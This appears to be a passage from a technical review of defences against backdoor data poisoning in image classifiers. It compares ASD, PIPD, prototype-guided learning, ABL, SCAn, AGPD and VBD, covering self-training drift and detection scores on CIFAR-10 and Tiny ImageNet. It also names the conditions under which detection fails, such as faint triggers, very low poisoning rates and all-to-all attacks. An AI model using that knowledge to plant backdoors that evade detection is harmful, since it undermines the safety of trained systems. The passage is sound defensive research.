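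The change from per-class to overall selection in the second stage also matters. Gao and colleagues found that selecting from the whole data set too early left too few images of some classes in the clean pool, and accuracy collapsed. Selecting within each class for too long let in poisoned images from the target class. This second problem would be severe in VBD's experiments. If ASD had to select half of each class, it would take 4,750 images from the CIFAR-10 airplane class, which would contain only 4,500 clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, at least 4,775 of the 5,225 images selected from the target class would be poisoned.

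Gao and colleagues report that at most 1.2% of the samples in the clean pool were poisoned at any point in training. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the final models averaged 93.3% accuracy and a 1.1% attack success rate. When the pool grew faster in the early stage, it took in many poisoned images and the defence failed. ASD still worked against all four attacks tested when up to three of the 100 starting images were poisoned. With four poisoned, a blended attack succeeded 99.9% of the time, while BadNets still failed. The defender can also start without any clean CIFAR-10 images. When Gao and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs instead, the attack success rate stayed below 4% and accuracy was about 92%.

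Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, measured how well ASD separates poisoned images from clean ones. Across seven attacks with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an average of 94.7% of the poisoned images were in the polluted pool, but so were 47.7% of the clean ones. The second figure is high because ASD puts half of the data set, 25,000 images, in the polluted pool. Only 2,500 images are poisoned, so even a perfect split would put 22,500 of the 47,500 clean images, or 47.4%, there. This is acceptable for ASD because it still trains on the images in that pool without their labels, but a defender who deleted the pool would lose nearly half of the clean images.

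Their own method, PIPD, needs no clean images, although it assumes that the defender knows the data set is poisoned. It first trains a network with a loss function that exaggerates the difference between images learned quickly and slowly. The 1% of images with the lowest loss become the poisoned set and the 20% with the highest loss become the clean set, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 and 10,000 images. PIPD then gives each channel of the network the score

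highest value in the poisoned set − (mean of the clean set + 3 × standard deviation of the clean set)

PIPD picks the channels with the highest scores in each layer, adds up each image's values in those channels, and divides the images into two groups by this sum. It then adds the group with the lower sums to the clean set and recalculates the scores. The poisoned set never changes. More clean images give a more accurate mean and standard deviation, and therefore a better choice of channels. PIPD repeats this eight times.

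In the same seven attacks, PIPD found 99.95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones, which is about one missed image and 29 false alarms per attack. Chen, Wu and Zhou also measured the effect of repeating the loop, at a poisoning rate of 20%, by training a model on the split from each round and testing the backdoor.

| Rounds | BadNets success rate | Blended success rate |
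|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.81% | 98.73% |
| 2 | 0.54% | 50.46% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 0.72% |
| 5 | 0.52% | 0.72% |

This is strong evidence that a loop can turn a useless first split into a good one. It does not show that VBD's loop does the same, because PIPD re-estimates which channels to use in each round, while VBD uses the same gradients throughout. PIPD also never removes images from the clean set, so a poisoned image that enters it by mistake stays there.

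PIPD worked well even when 80% of the images in its poisoned set were actually clean. It found at least 99.7% of the poisoned images in all five attacks tested, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.62%. It tolerates these errors because its formula uses the highest value in the poisoned set, so a few real poisoned images are enough to reveal a channel that responds to the trigger.

### When the starting set contains almost no poisoned images

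The defender may not have even a few poisoned images. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested both loops with only 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 150 images. It also used AdapBlend, an attack that adds cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Cover samples teach the network to sometimes ignore the trigger, so it learns the backdoor more slowly.

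Like ASD, their own method starts with ten clean images per class. It trains a network on these alone for five epochs, then averages the network's internal values for the clean images of each class to get one prototype per class. The method gives each training image the class of the nearest prototype as its pseudo-label, while keeping the number of images assigned to each class roughly equal. If the pseudo-label differs from the given label, the method leaves the image out of training. It recalculates the pseudo-labels for each batch, so an excluded image can return.

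This check fails once the network has learned the backdoor, because the pseudo-label for a stamped truck is then also "airplane". On its own, the check found 98% of the AdapBlend images at 5% poisoning but only 1% of the images with an ordinary pattern in the corner. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second check, which gives each image a weight from −1 to 1 based on how close its internal values are to those of the clean images with the same label. The network unlearns images with negative weights. Every five epochs, the method updates these weights and averages the new ones with the old to limit the effect of any single bad estimate.

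The table shows the share of poisoned images that each method found in Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The third attack, Freq, is a clean-label attack that uses a faint high-frequency pattern.

| Attack | Poisoned share of data | ASD | PIPD | Prototype-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern | 5% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Corner pattern | 0.3% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| AdapBlend | 5% | 39% | 0% | 96% |
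| AdapBlend | 0.3% | 33% | 0% | 86% |
| Freq | 5% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Freq | 0.3% | 62% | 0% | 93% |

The false alarm rate was 2% to 3% for the prototype-guided method, at most 2% for PIPD and about 50% for ASD. Since ASD treats half of the data set as polluted, a random split would have flagged about 50% of the poisoned images. ASD flagged only 12%, much worse than chance, and moved the rest into the clean pool.

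PIPD probably fails at 0.3% because its starting set contains hardly any poisoned images. The set is always the 500 images with the lowest loss, and only 150 images are poisoned at this rate, so at least 350 of the 500 must be clean. That alone should not cause the failure, since PIPD worked well with a set that was 80% clean. But Guo and colleagues also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, the earlier defence that supplies PIPD's loss function, and at this rate it found only 2% of the images poisoned with the corner pattern, or about three. Repeating the loop cannot help if nothing in the poisoned set responds to the trigger.

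Guo and colleagues ran their method without the rule on equal class sizes. The share of poisoned images it detected fell from 99% to 6%, false alarms rose from 2% to 88%, and the final model's accuracy dropped from 92% to 16%. They suggest that the poorly trained network placed every image near the same prototype and then trained only on images with that label. VBD cannot use this rule directly because, while a defender can reasonably expect ten image classes to be about equal in size, VBD's detector has to determine the split between clean and poisoned images.

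## When does self-training amplify its own early mistakes?

VBD trains its detector partly on the detector's own answers, so one wrong answer can make the same mistake more likely in the next round. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Mean teachers are better role models* (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) uses the term for this problem in a network that generates its own training targets, some of which will be wrong. If the targets count for too much in the loss, agreeing with them matters more than fitting the real labels, and the network stops learning anything new. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels.

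### Measuring confirmation bias on CIFAR-10

Arazo and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 or 4,000 labelled images and treated the rest as unlabelled. Their schedule resembles VBD's, with a ten-epoch warm-up on the labelled images and then new pseudo-labels after every epoch. They tested two remedies. The first puts at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100. The second, mixup, discourages overconfident predictions by training the network on weighted averages of two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% truck and 30% cat is labelled 0.7 truck and 0.3 cat.

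| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, a random batch contains about one labelled image, so the network learns almost entirely from its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues also trained a network on the 500 labelled images alone, and its test error was 43.6%. Plain self-training may well have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images, although the set-ups differ slightly.

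The network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply during training, and both remedies reduced it. The network's design mattered too. With both remedies and 500 labels, a Wide ResNet with 1.5 million parameters still had an error of 29.5%. Dropout at 10% cut the error to 14.1%, but at 30% the error was 30.6%. VBD's detector also uses dropout, so a defender should not assume that every rate will work.

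Early labels seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that more accurate pseudo-labels at the start of training improved the final classifier, which supports VBD's use of a warm-up.

### The same detector with different shares of poisoned images

Suppose the detector finds 80% of the poisoned images after the warm-up and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, the suspect class in the held-out data has 100 poisoned and 900 clean images. The detector labels 80 + 45 = 125 images "poisoned", and 64% of those labels are right. In the all-to-one attack, the class has 1,000 poisoned and 900 clean images. The detector wrongly flags the same 45 clean images but finds 800 poisoned ones, so about 95% of its "poisoned" labels are right.

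The general rule is easiest to see with odds:

right labels : wrong labels = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (poisoned images / clean images)

For this detector, the first factor is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Most of the "poisoned" labels are therefore wrong when clean images outnumber poisoned ones by more than 16 to 1, or when the poisoned share is below about 6%. At a 2% share, only about a quarter of those labels are right.

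Testing the detector on its synthetic examples would hide the problem. Half of those examples carry the stamp, so its precision on them would be 80 / 85, or 94%, even if its precision were only 64% on the class it was about to scan.

*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes the same problem in DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself with pseudo-labels. When later researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, its performance dropped suddenly and severely, an effect they called self-poisoning.

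### A loop that drifts

A toy model in which every image has a single score shows how a poor mix can get worse with each round. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for clean images and 3 for poisoned ones. The detector flags every image above a threshold, which starts at 1.5, halfway between the two means. After each round, the threshold moves to the midpoint between the average score of the flagged images and the average score of the rest.

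The threshold stays at 1.5 if half of the images are poisoned, because the two kinds of mistake balance, but it falls if 2% are poisoned.

| Round | Threshold | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 7% | 22% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 98% | 15% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 99% | 23% | 8% |
| Final | 0.13 | 99.8% | 45% | 4% |

In the first round, the flagged poisoned images have an average score of 3.14 and the flagged clean ones 1.94. Clean images make up more than three-quarters of the flagged group, so they pull its average down to 2.20. This lowers the midpoint used as the threshold, so more clean images cross it and pull the average down again. By the end, the loop flags about half of the clean images. A threshold of 2.80 would have made the fewest mistakes, so the loop moved the threshold in the wrong direction from the start.

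The final thresholds for the poisoned shares in VBD's experiments are as follows.

| Poisoned share | Final threshold | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (all-to-all) | 0.74 | 99% | 23% | 32% |
| 53% (CIFAR-10, all-to-one) | 1.51 | 93% | 7% | 94% |
| 96% (Tiny ImageNet, all-to-one) | 2.71 | 61% | 0.3% | almost 100% |

The last row shows the most dangerous case for the defender. When nearly the whole class is poisoned, the loop splits the poisoned images and labels 39% of them clean. At 10% poisoning, the loop discards nearly a quarter of the clean images, which is wasteful but safer.

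The drift depends on the midpoint rule, which is the same as k-means clustering with two groups. A classifier that reproduced its own labels exactly would leave the threshold at 1.5, keeping its mistakes but adding no new ones. VBD's detector is a small network with thousands of inputs, and it probably behaves somewhere between these two cases.

In practice, self-training can drift toward false alarms or toward missed detections. In Alam and colleagues' tests, an older self-training method, Adaptive Random Forest, flagged 92% of the harmless files in one collection of Windows programs but missed 80% of the malicious files in a collection of PDFs. The Windows collection was fairly balanced, so an uneven mix of harmless and malicious files cannot explain the false alarms there. Alam and colleagues attribute them to self-poisoning and a sensitive threshold.

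Label accuracy can also fall slowly. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trains on labels it generates itself. On a grid-navigation task, the share of correct labels fell from 99.1% in the first round to 93.8% in the twelfth. The problems also grew larger each round, so training on earlier mistakes may explain only part of the fall.

### How labelled examples hold the detector in place

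VBD's detector also trains on stamped and unstamped images whose labels never change. In the toy model, these images add fixed sets of clean scores around 0 and poisoned scores around 3, and each average includes both the fixed and the pseudo-labelled images. With 2% poisoned and equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled images, the threshold stops at 1.36 instead of 0.13, and precision is 18% instead of 4%. With eight times as many labelled images, the threshold stops at 1.48.

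The ratio of synthetic to pseudo-labelled examples therefore matters, and the VBD paper's text and pseudocode disagree on it. For an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, the text implies about 18 synthetic examples for each pseudo-labelled image. At that ratio, the toy threshold stays at 1.49 and precision at 60%. The pseudocode, with batches of 256 originals, implies about one synthetic example for every two pseudo-labelled images, which gives a threshold of 1.33 and a precision of 54%. Without synthetic examples, precision would be 32%.

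The synthetic examples hold the threshold near a fixed value, even when that value is wrong. If stamped copies averaged 2 because the recovered pattern was too faint, they would pull the threshold toward 1, where the detector flags 16% of clean images. Real airplanes might also score higher than trucks and cats. If they averaged 1, a threshold of 1.5 would flag 31% of them. In an equal mix of clean and poisoned images, the loop on its own would move the threshold to 2, reducing false alarms to 16% but missing more poisoned images. Many synthetic examples would prevent that correction. A defender who trusts the recovered pattern should therefore give the synthetic examples more weight. Doubt about the pattern is a reason to give them less, but only if the suspect class contains clean and poisoned images in fairly equal numbers.

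### When theory predicts improvement

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that self-training can correct wrong pseudo-labels under certain conditions. They treat two images as neighbours if small changes to each, such as a slight shift or distortion, can produce the same image. Their main condition, expansion, requires every small part of a class to have a neighbourhood larger than itself:

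P(neighbourhood of *V*) ≥ min(*c* × P(*V*), 1)

Here *V* is any set of images that makes up at most a share *a* of the class, P measures shares of the class, and *c* is greater than 1. Suppose the detector mislabels 10% of the clean airplanes, and *c* = 3. The neighbourhood of those airplanes covers at least 30% of the class, so at least 20% of the class are correctly labelled neighbours. If training also penalises the network for giving neighbours different labels, the network can learn the correct labels for the mislabelled airplanes. A second condition, separation, requires that images from different classes are rarely neighbours, because otherwise labels would also spread between classes.

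VBD meets these conditions poorly. It does not use the penalty on neighbours, so the theorem does not apply to it. A defender could add the penalty, but would have to choose the image changes carefully, because shifting or flipping an image moves the trigger away from the position the detector checks. The detector also takes gradients as input, and these change abruptly when a unit in the simple poisoned model switches on or off, so two similar images can have very different gradients. A clean airplane image with a bright cloud in the corner may also have the same gradient as a poisoned one, which would violate separation.

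*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) examines what happens when the data change after a classifier is trained on labelled examples. In one test, a model learned to classify school portraits by gender from pictures taken between 1905 and 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this only to 77%. Self-training on each period in turn raised it to 84%, because the portraits changed little enough between periods for most of the pseudo-labels to be right.

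For linear classifiers, they prove that after one step

new loss ≤ 2 / (1 − *ρR*) × old loss + *α*\* + sampling error

where *ρ* is the largest distance that any example moves, 1/*R* is the margin the classifier keeps between its boundary and the data, and *α*\* is the lowest possible loss on the new data. If examples move by half the margin, the first factor is 4, so a loss of 5% could grow to 20% plus the other terms. The bound multiplies at every step, and Kumar and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow exponentially. If the shift is larger than the margin, the bound does not apply. In one of their examples, a classifier that is perfect on the original data gets everything wrong on the new data, and self-training there does not help.

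The airplane detector has to jump from trucks, cats and other classes to airplanes in one step, and nobody has measured how large that jump is compared with the detector's margin. The proof also assumes that the shares of the two labels stay the same, but in VBD the poisoned share changes from 50% in the synthetic examples to anywhere from 10% to 96% in the suspect class. Adding suspect images little by little would not make the jump gradual in the sense the proof requires, because each new image would still be an airplane. Kumar and colleagues tried mixing in more and more images from the target data, and it did not help.

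They also find that regularisation, which limits the size of the classifier's weights, is essential even with unlimited data. Without it, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on rotated handwritten digits. An unregularised model can fit its own labels perfectly by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

Kumar and colleagues also consider hard labels essential, while Arazo and colleagues got better results with soft ones. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Arazo and colleagues add an entropy penalty that pushes each prediction toward a single class, much as hard labels do.

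These results are guarantees for particular methods, and self-training can work without them, so none of them proves that VBD's loop will fail. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes another guarantee, for linear classifiers, but it requires a good starting point, and a defender facing an unfamiliar class cannot check whether they have one.

### Thresholds and better confidence

The most common remedy is to use only the pseudo-labels that the model is confident about. ADAPT, Alam and colleagues' own method, sets one threshold for harmless files and another for malicious ones. Each month it updates them with the formula

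new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × old threshold

where the average covers the new files that the model assigns to that class, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so the model is less confident about it, and a single high threshold would exclude the new malware that the model most needs to learn. For one data set, the tuned starting thresholds for a neural network were 0.98 for harmless files and 0.63 for malicious ones.

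ADAPT also uses mixup to improve calibration. In a well-calibrated model, 90% of the labels given with 90% confidence are right. In addition, ADAPT creates altered copies of files by swapping some of their features with those of other files in the same class.

On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, ADAPT raised the F1 score of XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, from 44.9% to 57.1%. Monthly retraining with the true labels gave 68.3%. On a second Android collection, the neural network scored 85.2% with the full method, 81.2% with a single fixed threshold, and 81.5% without mixup. For XGBoost, either change lowered the score by less than half a percentage point. The neural network's larger drops are more relevant to VBD, whose detector is also a neural network.

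Alam and colleagues chose their thresholds using later files with known labels, but a VBD defender has no labelled airplanes to use this way. The low threshold for malware also let in more wrong labels, especially after four years, and XGBoost's false-alarm rate on the second collection rose from 1.0% to 2.3%. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) tested three adaptive threshold rules on image segmentation, and they did worse than a strict threshold in two of three runs. With very small batches, their results peaked within five epochs and then declined.

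If the threshold is strict, the model may learn little from the images that pass it. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted pseudo-labels were right, but the resulting classifiers were not consistently better than ones that received the same number of extra updates on labelled images.

Thresholds also can't remove a mistake that the detector makes confidently. If an airplane with a cloud in the corner has the same gradient as a poisoned image, the detector assigns both the same confidence. The defender then needs a different source of information, such as another kind of input to the detector or a person's judgment.

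### Labelled data during and after self-training

Requiring a minimum number of labelled images per batch helped Arazo and colleagues' classifier, but setting the minimum too high increased the error. With 500 labels, the error was 13.1% when each batch of 100 had at least 8 labelled images, and 19.4% when it had at least 64. The network probably saw the same few images too often, which is less likely in VBD because it stamps each image again with a new opacity.

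*MAST* (Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested a binary detector in a situation similar to VBD's. The detector learned to find animal sounds from expert-labelled rainforest recordings made in one place on one day, then trained on its own labels for unlabelled recordings, and finally trained again on the expert labels to reduce false alarms. On recordings from other dates, its F1 score rose from 43.0% to 55.9%, with recall rising from 29.7% to 46.0% and precision falling from 78.1% to 71.2%. On recordings from the original day, its F1 score fell from 79.2% to 73.4%. Self-training made the detector better on unfamiliar data and worse on familiar data, which a VBD defender would accept because only the suspect class matters.

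Xu and colleagues finish training on reliable labels, while VBD finishes with several epochs on a frozen set of pseudo-labels mixed with synthetic examples. A defender could try finishing on the synthetic examples alone, which would weaken the effect of wrong pseudo-labels but bring back any error in the recovered trigger's colour.

Defenders can also use labelled data to decide whether to start self-training. *ExiST* (2026), a method for outlining organs in medical scans, first tests its pseudo-labels on held-out scans with known labels. For CT scans, it starts self-training only if at least 85% of the accepted pseudo-labels are right and they correct at least 1.5 times as many mistakes as they introduce. The detector in the earlier example would meet the 85% threshold in the all-to-one attack, where 95% of its accepted labels are right, but not in the all-to-all attack, where 64% are. For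 such a test, a defender would need a person to inspect perhaps 50 of the flagged airplanes, since synthetic examples would give a misleading result. Faint triggers would make that inspection difficult.

### Fixing the expected share

If the defender knows roughly how many images belong to each class, training can penalise predictions that depart from those shares. Arazo and colleagues add the penalty

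*R* = Σ *p* × log(*p* / *h*)

where *p* is the expected share of each class, *h* is the network's average predicted probability for it, and the sum runs over all classes. The penalty is zero when the two match. On CIFAR-10, with ten equal classes and 500 labels, reducing the weight of this penalty from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the error from 13.7% to 29.6%. When they also increased the weight of the entropy penalty from 0.4 to 2, the error reached 84.0%, close to the 90% that random guessing would give. Pushing a network to be certain, without a rule to keep the classes balanced, can make it assign nearly everything to a few of them.

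A VBD defender does not know what share of the images is poisoned, and assuming an equal split between clean and poisoned images would be harmful in an all-to-all attack. A detector that correctly labelled 10% of the images as poisoned would receive a penalty of 0.51, while one that wrongly labelled half of them as poisoned would receive none.

The defender could try to estimate the share from the detector's first labels:

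poisoned share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With 80% recall and 5% false alarms, a flagged share of 12.5% gives the correct answer of 10%. But the two rates would have to come from the synthetic examples. If the real false-alarm rate on airplanes were 10%, the detector would flag 17% of the class and the formula would give 16%. The estimate can separate an all-to-all attack from an all-to-one attack, but it is too inaccurate to use as a strict rule.

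A weaker version limits each class's influence without fixing its size. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) selects the most confident pixels separately for foreground and background, then gives the two groups equal total weight. For VBD, this would stop 900 clean images from dominating 100 poisoned ones, but half of the weight would still go to the "poisoned" labels. At 64% precision, more than a third of those labels would be wrong, unless the most confident ones were also the most accurate.

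### A second network or a fresh start

A network can also learn from labels that come from somewhere other than its latest weights. Tarvainen and Valpola's method, Mean Teacher, keeps a running average of the network's weights and uses the averaged network to produce the targets:

new average = *α* × old average + (1 − *α*) × current weights

A single bad update then has little effect on the targets. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, averaging the weights reduced the error to 4.4%, from 9.7% when the network supplied its own targets. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error fell only from 13.2% to 12.3%. Tarvainen and Valpola set *α* to 0.99 early in training, so that bad weights soon lost their influence, and to 0.999 later. At 0.999, the average covers about 1,000 updates. VBD makes only about 630 updates in the airplane example with batches of 256 originals, so it would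 need a lower *α*.

In co-training, two networks learn from each other's predictions. This works best when they make different mistakes, and Wei and colleagues note that the original analyses assumed two independent views of each example. The results are mixed. In a comparison by Arazo and colleagues, Deep Co-Training had an error rate of 9.0% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, against 11.4% for Mean Teacher, but it did worse than Mean Teacher on CIFAR-100. Their own single network beat both. Alam and colleagues adapted Insomnia, a co-training method, for malware. On two of their five data sets it did better than the best classifier that was not updated, and on the other three it did worse.

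For VBD, one detector could use gradients and another could use pixels, and the loop could keep only the labels they agree on. An airplane with a cloud in the corner might cause an error in the first but not the second. But both would still learn from the same recovered pattern, so they would share any mistake in it. An outside detector would avoid this shared mistake, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that external teachers can pass on their own biases. For instance, Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector flagged most of the clean images when they moved it from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs.

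The defender can also restart the detector from random weights in each round. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns users' preferences from comparisons, does this before every round and adjusts its confidence scores using labelled data only. ADAPT retrains its tree-based models from scratch every month. A restart removes what the old weights had memorised, but the new detector still trains on the old detector's labels. The new detector can correct scattered mistakes, which are hard for a fresh network to fit, but it will probably relearn a consistent one, such as flagging every airplane with a bright corner. The ADAPT ablation did not isolate the effect of restarts.

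### Self-training on a backdoored classifier

Self-training could also be a defence, since it replaces the attacker's labels with a network's predictions. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*. They used 20% of the data as the labelled set and put a 5 by 5 trigger on 10% of the images in it. The attack had a 100% success rate against a classifier trained on this set. They then retrained the classifier on pseudo-labels alone, in four rounds, each time adding more of the images it was most confident about.

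Using only the other 80% of the data reduced the attack's success rate to 0.81% when those images were clean, but left it at 100% when 10% of them carried the trigger. The rate also stayed near 100% when the original labelled images were included, even with their labels removed. The backdoored classifier had already learned to assign triggered images to the target class, so its pseudo-labels restored the labels the attacker had chosen. Selecting confident predictions does not help, because the classifier is usually very confident about images with a trigger.

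Pal and colleagues then cropped each image to half, resized it and flipped it upside down before the classifier labelled it. This often removes or moves the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images, with and without this step.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of unlabelled images | Success rate, plain | Success rate, augmented | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, augmented |
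|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 10% | 100% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| Colour | 10% | 99.98% | 50.9% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Grey | 1% | 100% | 2.4% | 80.9% | 73.4% |
| Colour | 1% | 100% | 5.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

Strong augmentation worked well when few of the unlabelled images were poisoned, but it lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. In a preliminary test with the grey trigger, the first labels came from clustering the images with a network trained without labels. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0.92%, with an accuracy of 72.0%.

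Attackers can target pseudo-labelling itself, because they may control some of the unlabelled data. Unlike Pal and colleagues' classifier, VBD's detector is supposed to respond to the trigger. If the warm-up has taught the detector the right pattern, self-training will tend to preserve that response. Cropping and flipping would be a poor choice for VBD, because they would hide the pattern the detector has to find.

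## How accurately are poisoned samples found?

VBD finds nearly all the poisoned images when the trigger is opaque and the attacker targets a single class. It does worse when the trigger is faint or the attacker targets every class, and it finds no poisoned images in an attack on Tiny ImageNet that combines the two.

### Eighty settings and four detectors

Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet with one of six triggers, at opacities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Four of the triggers cover 3 by 3 pixels: a white square, a green square, a white grid and a coloured grid. The other two are a cartoon cat of 10 by 14 pixels and a large one that spans the image. The all-to-one attacks used all six triggers and the all-to-all attacks used only the four 3 by 3 triggers, which gave 24 and 16 settings per data set, or 80 in total. They ran each setting five times, with a new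 target class each time for the all-to-one attacks.

VBD's three rivals were AGPD, which compares gradients inside a network with those of a clean reference image, and two older methods.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, ABL, that relies on networks learning poisoned images sooner than clean ones. Early in training, ABL raises an image's loss whenever it drops below 0.5. This keeps most clean images near that value while poisoned ones fall below it. ABL then flags the preset share of images with the lowest loss and makes the network unlearn them.

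*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SCAn, which splits the values in a trained network's second-to-last layer into a part that identifies the class and a part for variation, such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. If two groups describe a class better than one, SCAn treats the class as poisoned.

The table shows mean F1 scores in per cent. The averages for the 48 all-to-one and 32 all-to-all settings are calculated from the paper's results.

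| Attack | Data set | VBD | ABL | AGPD | SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, opaque (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 81.0 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| All-to-one, opaque (BadNets) | Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 92.3 | 73.9 | 97.4 |
| All-to-one, 10% opacity | CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 68.6 | 90.4 | 92.8 |
| All-to-one, 10% opacity | Tiny ImageNet | 83.1 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
| All-to-all, opaque (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 55.8 | 84.9 | 0.0 |
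| All-to-all, opaque (BadNets) | Tiny ImageNet | 66.5 | 43.5 | 33.9 | 0.0 |
| All-to-all, 10% opacity | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 14.1 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| All-to-all, 10% opacity | Tiny ImageNet | 0.0 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| All 48 all-to-one settings | Both | 95.2 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 92.2 |
| All 32 all-to-all settings | Both | 54.0 | 32.4 | 54.3 | 0.2 |
| All 80 settings | Both | 78.7 | 62.5 | 70.8 | 55.4 |

Among the opaque all-to-one triggers, VBD scored lowest on the white square, with 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 95.9% on Tiny ImageNet. It scored at least 98.7% on all the others. SCAn also had its lowest CIFAR-10 score on the white square. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because a photograph that already has a white corner looks the same with or without the trigger.

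### Where VBD's lead comes from

VBD's overall lead over AGPD comes entirely from the all-to-one attacks, since the two are level on all-to-all attacks. SCAn finishes last overall only because it fails on all-to-all attacks. On all-to-one attacks, which have a single target class, it is a close second to VBD. The overall average weights the two kinds of attack 60 to 40, which reflects how many triggers Aseervatham and colleagues could use in each rather than how often attackers would choose each kind.

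SCAn narrowly beats VBD on all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, both with opaque triggers and at 50% opacity, where it leads by 99.1% to 98.7%. AGPD beats VBD on blended all-to-all attacks, averaging 52.6% against 45.3%, but it leads only on the fainter triggers. At 50% opacity, VBD leads by 91.7% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and by 42.6% to 35.1% on Tiny ImageNet. This fits how the two methods work, since VBD, unlike AGPD, has to extract a pattern before it can search for it.

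There is good evidence that SCAn fails when many classes are poisoned. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest that it cannot detect an attack when at least half of the classes are poisoned. Yuan and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0 for SCAn on two all-to-all attacks, and on five more attacks in which five of CIFAR-10's ten classes were targets. They suspect that SCAn fails because it searches for unusual classes, and too many classes are unusual in these attacks.

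AGPD's averages are low for a different reason. It seems to have sorted the images very well in some runs and not at all in others, probably because it sometimes failed to flag the target class. Against the opaque large cartoon on CIFAR-10, it averaged 79.4% with a standard deviation of 44.4 points, which four runs at about 99.2% and one at 0 would produce almost exactly. For the white square on Tiny ImageNet, it averaged 59.2% with a standard deviation of 54.0 points, which fits three runs at about 98.7% and two at 0.

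Aseervatham and colleagues think the cartoon's size makes poisoned images hard for AGPD to distinguish from clean ones. That may explain why AGPD scored 0 against it in all five runs on Tiny ImageNet, but it does not explain four near-perfect runs on CIFAR-10. VBD's standard deviation was at most 2.6 points for any opaque all-to-one trigger, so its advantage over AGPD comes largely from rarely missing the target class.

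### Why scores collapse on Tiny ImageNet

For opaque all-to-all attacks, VBD's score drops from 93.6% on CIFAR-10 to 66.5% on Tiny ImageNet. One likely cause is that too few of the suspects are poisoned, which can make the variance test fail. VBD takes 20 suspects, but Tiny ImageNet's held-out fifth has only about 10 poisoned images per class. This is an inference from the set-up in the VBD paper. The released code would show whether the experiments used 20 suspects for both data sets.

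The shortage cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same for every trigger, yet VBD scored 85.0% with the green square and 83.9% with the coloured grid, but only 52.3% with the white grid and 44.8% with the white square. Mixing clean images into the suspects would disrupt the variance test for green almost as much as for white. In the earlier example, a half-and-half mix raised the variance from 3,600 to about 6,400 with a white square. With a pure green square, the same mix would raise it to about 5,700.

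The other detectors don't use 20 suspects, but they also got worse. AGPD fell from 84.9% to 33.9% and ABL from 55.8% to 43.5%. So the attack may be harder to detect when each trigger appears on only 50 images.

VBD's final scan offers another possible cause. It runs every pattern detector on every training image and flags the image if any one of them responds. An all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet can require 200 detectors, so each clean image has 200 chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of clean images, independently of the others. The share flagged by at least one is then

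1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

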